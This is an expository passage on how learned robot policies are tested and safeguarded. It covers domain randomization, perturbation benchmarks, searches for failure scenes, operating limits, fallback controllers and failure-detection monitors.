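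Researchers tested the new training method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 meters tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained several copies of each policy from different random starts. On the laboratory floor, the copies trained with ordinary domain randomization walked about as well as those trained with the new method. On a gym mat 6 centimeters thick, all the copies trained with ordinary domain randomization fell, while all those trained with the new method stayed up.

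The mat was only 2 meters long, so crossing it takes 5 seconds at the commanded 0.4 meters per second. A longer test in a second simulator gave a similar result. The robot had to walk for a minute on soft, uneven ground with altered feet, all conditions absent from training. All three ordinary copies collapsed within 6 seconds, while the three new ones kept walking but averaged 0.47 meters per second instead of the commanded 0.8.

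Engineers often learn from the real robot which conditions to vary in simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) added rough ground to its simulation because the ankles were too stiff when its final policy first ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Another humanoid, Atlas R1, needed varied joint friction because its ankle mechanism tended to stick. Aljalbout and colleagues describe programs that widen the ranges of variation as a policy improves, or estimate them from recordings of the real robot. These programs partly answer the Paris group's objection that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing the ranges, but someone still has to put a feature into the simulator before a program can choose its range.

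### Fifteen ways to change a task

Randomized training can't guarantee that a policy will cope with a given room, so testers also need to find the range of conditions it can handle. Jakobi did this for three corridor widths. REALM, the simulator whose results best matched those of real robots in the previous section's comparison, can vary a task in 15 ways.

| What changes | Kinds of change |
|---|---|
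| The image | Blur and contrast; extra objects; position of the outside camera; color and brightness of the light |
| The instruction | Different verbs and missing articles; naming the object by its properties, by its place in the scene, by a human need or by a fact about the world |
| The object or the movement | The object's weight, position, or size and shape; a different familiar object; an unfamiliar object; a different skill |

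Sedlacek and colleagues, who developed REALM, ran three policies on ten tasks, 25 times in the normal setting and 25 times with each change, or 4,000 runs per policy. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by how many steps of the task the robot completed. If *d* is the difference between a policy's average score on a task with and without the change, the size of the change's effect is

effect = √(average of *d*² over all policies and tasks)

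Squaring keeps gains and losses from canceling out. If moving the camera raises the score by 0.2 on five tasks and lowers it by 0.2 on the other five, the average difference is zero but the effect is 0.2. This mattered for the camera because a new viewpoint sometimes improved a policy's score. The measure shows how sensitive a policy is to a change, but a tester has to look at the scores to see whether the change does harm.

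Unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by moving the object, adding clutter, and giving instructions that required general knowledge. Lighting and blur had the smallest effects, perhaps because the policies had learned from recordings made under many visual conditions. Sedlacek and colleagues checked the simulator against nearly 800 paired runs on a real robot, but these covered only five of the 15 changes and none of the changes to the instruction, so the ranking of the instruction changes is less certain.

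### Which cameras must stay in place

REALM compares a policy's performance before and after a change. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how far a condition can shift before the policy fails. Its benchmark has 120 simulated tasks. The best of the five policies tested, π0.5, succeeded in 28 percent of runs, and in 15.3 percent when the instructions were vague.

For the sensitivity analysis, they used two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in it. They shifted the cameras and objects at random, then trained a network to estimate which shifts were typical of successful runs. By Bayes' rule,

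P(shift | success) ∝ P(success | shift) × P(shift)

Suppose a third of the runs have a small camera shift, a third a medium one and a third a large one, and the policy succeeds in 90, 50 and 10 percent of them. Runs with small shifts then make up 60 percent of the successes (90 of every 150), and runs with large shifts make up about 7 percent. If the camera's position didn't matter, each group would make up a third.

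In Yang and colleagues' results, the successful runs were mostly those in which the wrist camera had hardly moved, but runs could still succeed when the outside camera had moved much farther. The success rates for three of the policies show the same pattern, except that π0 did poorly in most conditions.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Different table textures | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
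| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Outside camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Anyone operating a robot with π0.5 should check the wrist camera's mounting before each shift and worry less about the table. But results for one policy don't necessarily apply to another. Yang and colleagues describe the models as robust to lighting changes. This is true of π0.5 and mostly true of π0-FAST, but π0 never succeeded with shadows or overexposure.

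The evidence that RoboLab predicts real performance is limited. RoboLab ranks policies in the same order as RoboArena's tests on real robots, but only four policies have been tested in both. A random ranking of four policies would match that order one time in 24.

Both studies mostly change one kind of condition at a time. A policy may tolerate a dim lamp and a shifted camera separately but fail when both occur together. Even if each of REALM's 15 changes were either on or off, there would be 32,768 combinations, far too many to test them all.

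### Searching for ordinary scenes that fail

A search program can look for the combinations that matter. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, adapted the kind of search that gave the Paris group's six-legged robot its map of gaits. Their map holds scenes in which a policy tends to fail. Each scene is an ordinary tabletop described by 25 numbers, such as the positions of the objects, camera and lamp and the color of the table. The search works as follows:

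1. The program proposes eight scenes. If a scene no longer fits the instruction, for example because the bowl "next to the plate" is now far from it, a second program moves the objects back as little as possible.
2. The policy tries each scene four times in simulation, and the program records how often it fails.
3. The program also records the activity in one of the policy's last layers at the start of a run and compresses it to two numbers. These determine where the scene belongs on a grid of 100 by 100 cells.
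4. The program adjusts its next proposals toward scenes that cause more failures than earlier ones in the same cell, or that belong in cells it has rarely filled.

The search gives no credit for a scene in which the policy fails all four times, because the scene may be impossible for that policy. Without a rule like this, the search would probably fill up with impossible scenes. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed every attempt in every scene, so they learned nothing about the limits of what it could do.

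On the standard versions of its ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded 98.4 percent of the time. It succeeded only 38.0 percent of the time in a held-out set of scenes discovered by a search of 3,200 runs, and 77.4 percent of the time in difficult scenes found by making small random changes to the standard ones.

The scenes were chosen because π0.5 had failed in them, so the 38.0 percent does not estimate how it would do in an average kitchen. The search also did not always find the hardest scenes. π0-FAST succeeded 29.2 percent of the time in scenes made by random changes and 54.8 percent in those the search found. The search more consistently produced variety, finding a wider range of scenes for all three policies tested, measured by how different the images looked. In *FATE-VLA* (2026), another search method, tried on four models, similarly uncovered more failures and more varied ones than random testing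 did.

A map of failures is also useful for training. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 further on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes. Its success rate in held-out scenes rose from 38.0 to 81.8 percent, while its success rate on the standard tasks fell slightly, to 95.6 percent.

Like the gait map, this map has gaps. None of the 25 numbers describes an object's weight or how slippery it is, so searching over them can't find a failure that depends on either. The two numbers that determine a scene's cell capture only about half of the variation in the recorded activity, so two scenes that affect the policy quite differently can share a cell. A cell may also be empty only because the program didn't search there for long enough.

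### Operating limits

An operator who knows which conditions make a robot fail can avoid them by setting an operating limit, a rule about where and when the robot may run. For example, if a company finds that its driverless cars sometimes drive into construction closures on freeways, it could forbid the cars to enter closures or take them off freeways.

The freeway ban is much broader than the fault, but it is easier to enforce. Route-planning software can exclude all freeways, whereas a rule against entering construction closures works only if the car detects the closure in time or someone has already marked it on a map.

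Similarly, a robot arm's operator can check the wrist camera's position before work starts, but can't easily guarantee that no unfamiliar object will appear on the table.

Such limits are needed even when the average record is good. If closures make up one mile in 10,000, the cars could crash there 100 times as often as elsewhere and their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1 percent. The gantry robot's one difficult starting position was similarly obscured in its average.

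### A simple controller in reserve

Some conditions will get past any limit, so engineers also put a second controller on the robot. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement. A high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the machine but isn't guaranteed to be safe. A simple, safe controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between the two using a rule that engineers design for each machine. Engineers first used this arrangement to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

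Like Brooks's layers, the Simplex architecture starts with a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly before they add anything more ambitious. But the Simplex monitor can take control away from the more ambitious part, whereas in Brooks's robot Allen, a higher layer could switch off collision avoidance and nothing checked its commands.

The robot's safety then depends on the monitor switching early enough. Suppose an arm moves at 50 centimeters per second and needs 10 centimeters to brake. If the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the arm travels another 10 centimeters in that time, so the monitor has to start responding when an obstacle is at least 20 centimeters away. If it starts at 15 centimeters, the arm will hit the obstacle even if the braking controller works perfectly.

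An engineer can write a distance rule in one line because distance is easy to measure. No such rule can detect that a robot is putting a lid in the wrong place, so researchers build failure detectors that estimate from the robot's behavior whether a task is going wrong.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors a learned policy in two ways. First, it compares the policy's successive plans. Each plan covers a short stretch of movement and overlaps with the next, and differences where they overlap indicate erratic behavior. Second, it uses a general vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing.

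The two parts catch different failures. In tests where the policy failed smoothly, for example by steadily placing a cover in the wrong spot, the comparison of plans detected only 12 percent of the failures. Sentinel as a whole detected 88 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 11 percent of successful runs. The best vision-language model in one of these tests was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so current models may well do better.

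Whether these rates are good enough depends on how often the policy fails. If a policy succeeds in half of 1,000 runs, Sentinel would raise 440 correct alarms and 55 false ones. If a better policy succeeds in 950 of the 1,000 runs, the same rates give 44 correct alarms and about 105 false ones, so about 70 percent of the alarms are false. As a policy improves, people may therefore start to ignore a detector that was useful when the policy was poor.

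### Setting the alarm level

Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold using conformal calibration. The researchers recorded 19 successful runs of a policy and used the highest score from any of them as the threshold.

This limits false alarms. If a twentieth successful run takes place under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than the other 19. This is true however the detector works, whether it is a large neural network or a simple formula.

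The 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over many possible sets of 19 runs. A team has only one set, and the threshold it gives may be too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent can be as high as 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. More calibration runs would reduce this risk. Because the method uses only successful runs, it also guarantees nothing about missed failures, and even a detector that never raised an alarm would pass.

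The calibration no longer holds if conditions change, which is when a monitor is most needed. In a new room, unfamiliar images may raise the scores of successful runs or lower those of failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) addresses this by training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes. Like domain randomization, this approach has the weakness that someone has to choose what to alter.

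Combining failure detectors reduces missed failures but can add false alarms. The combined detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of its two methods does. One method reliably catches many failures, including dangerous movements, and the other can respond before the robot moves erratically. If each method gives false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, the combination could give them in up to 10 percent. *VLA-FAIL* tested the combined detector on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy.

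A correct alarm is useful only if the robot or a person can still act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes measuring this by returning the robot and its policy to a saved state, trying different interventions from there, and comparing how much each one hinders completion of the task. The same late warning may leave enough time to fix a misplaced lid but not to save a glass slipping out of the gripper.

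### When stopping is unsafe

The obvious safe controller stops the robot, which suits a slow arm over an empty table but can be dangerous for other robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that freezing a legged robot mid-step may make it fall. Cutting the power can also make a robot drop its load, and a car that stops in a freeway lane puts its passengers and the drivers behind it at risk.

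The survey describes a fallback ladder, a ranked list of responses that don't rely on whatever has failed. If a robot's camera fails, for example, it can't use a fallback that needs the camera. The robot can also ask a person for help, but a remote operator needs time to respond. If the robot can't safely continue for that long, it needs a safe way to wait.

Whether a walking robot can stop safely changes from moment to moment. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) treats safe stopping as a property of the robot's state. The researchers use simulation to find the states from which a fixed stopping controller brings a humanoid to a safe stop, then train a neural network to predict from the current state whether the controller will succeed. They concentrate further simulations on the regions of the state space where failures occur, which reduced the most dangerous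 error, predicting a safe stop when the robot would fall.

The stopping controller's behavioral envelope is the set of states from which it can stop the robot safely. Switching to that controller is safe only while the robot is inside the envelope, so the monitor should switch before the robot leaves it. For states outside the envelope, the researchers suggest adding a recovery policy that would first bring the robot back inside. This policy would be another layer, and the conditions under which it works would also need testing.

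It also shows that such systems can be more complex than the original idea of a simple controller in reserve. The stopping controller may be simple, but the monitor is a neural network trained on simulated falls. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, the monitor may wrongly predict that the robot can stop. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor on the robot in much the same way as the policy it protects.

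### Looking inside a policy

The evolved networks that Cliff and his colleagues analyzed had only 15 and 16 units. The language network inside OpenVLA-OFT has 7 billion connection strengths, and a single layer outputs 4,096 numbers for each piece of its input. Researchers can record all of this activity, as Cliff and his colleagues did, but they can't tell from the recordings alone how the network works.

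One way around this is to train a small network to interpret the recordings. *SAFE* (2025) recorded the internal activity of policies during successful and failed runs, then trained a detector to estimate from that activity how likely the task was to fail. In tests with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, the detector also worked on tasks that were not in its training data, which suggests that some of the activity that accompanies failure is the same from one task to another.

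This is a real finding about the inside of these policies, but it differs in kind from the analysis of C1, the 15-unit network. Cliff and his colleagues could explain that one unit blocked another while the view was bright, and what the robot did as a result. SAFE can show that a pattern of activity accompanies failure, but not that the pattern causes it. The pattern might only reflect an image in which the gripper is far from the cup. To find out, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the robot's behavior changes, just as they would test a sensor's role by covering it.

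A policy's internal activity can also help check a simulator. Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one robot run in the laboratory and in the REALM simulator, and compared which parts of the images π0 weighted most. Over about 280 frames, the similarity was 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical. This suggests the simulated images affect the policy in much the same way as real ones. The same score for two unrelated scenes would make it easier to judge how high 0.85 is.

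Researchers can still remove parts one at a time on a small scale. Switching off each of the 4,096 numbers in one layer in turn, and running the policy for ten simulated minutes each time, would take about four weeks of simulated time. Many simulators running in parallel could finish that in hours. But some parts of Thompson's circuit mattered only in combination, and the layer has about 8.4 million pairs. Testing every pair would take about 160 years of simulated time and would still leave out groups of three or more and the other layers.

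Internal analysis also requires access to the network, which only the developer has for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models at the top of Playground's robot index. A robot maker that uses one of them can still vary the conditions, map failures and add a fallback controller.
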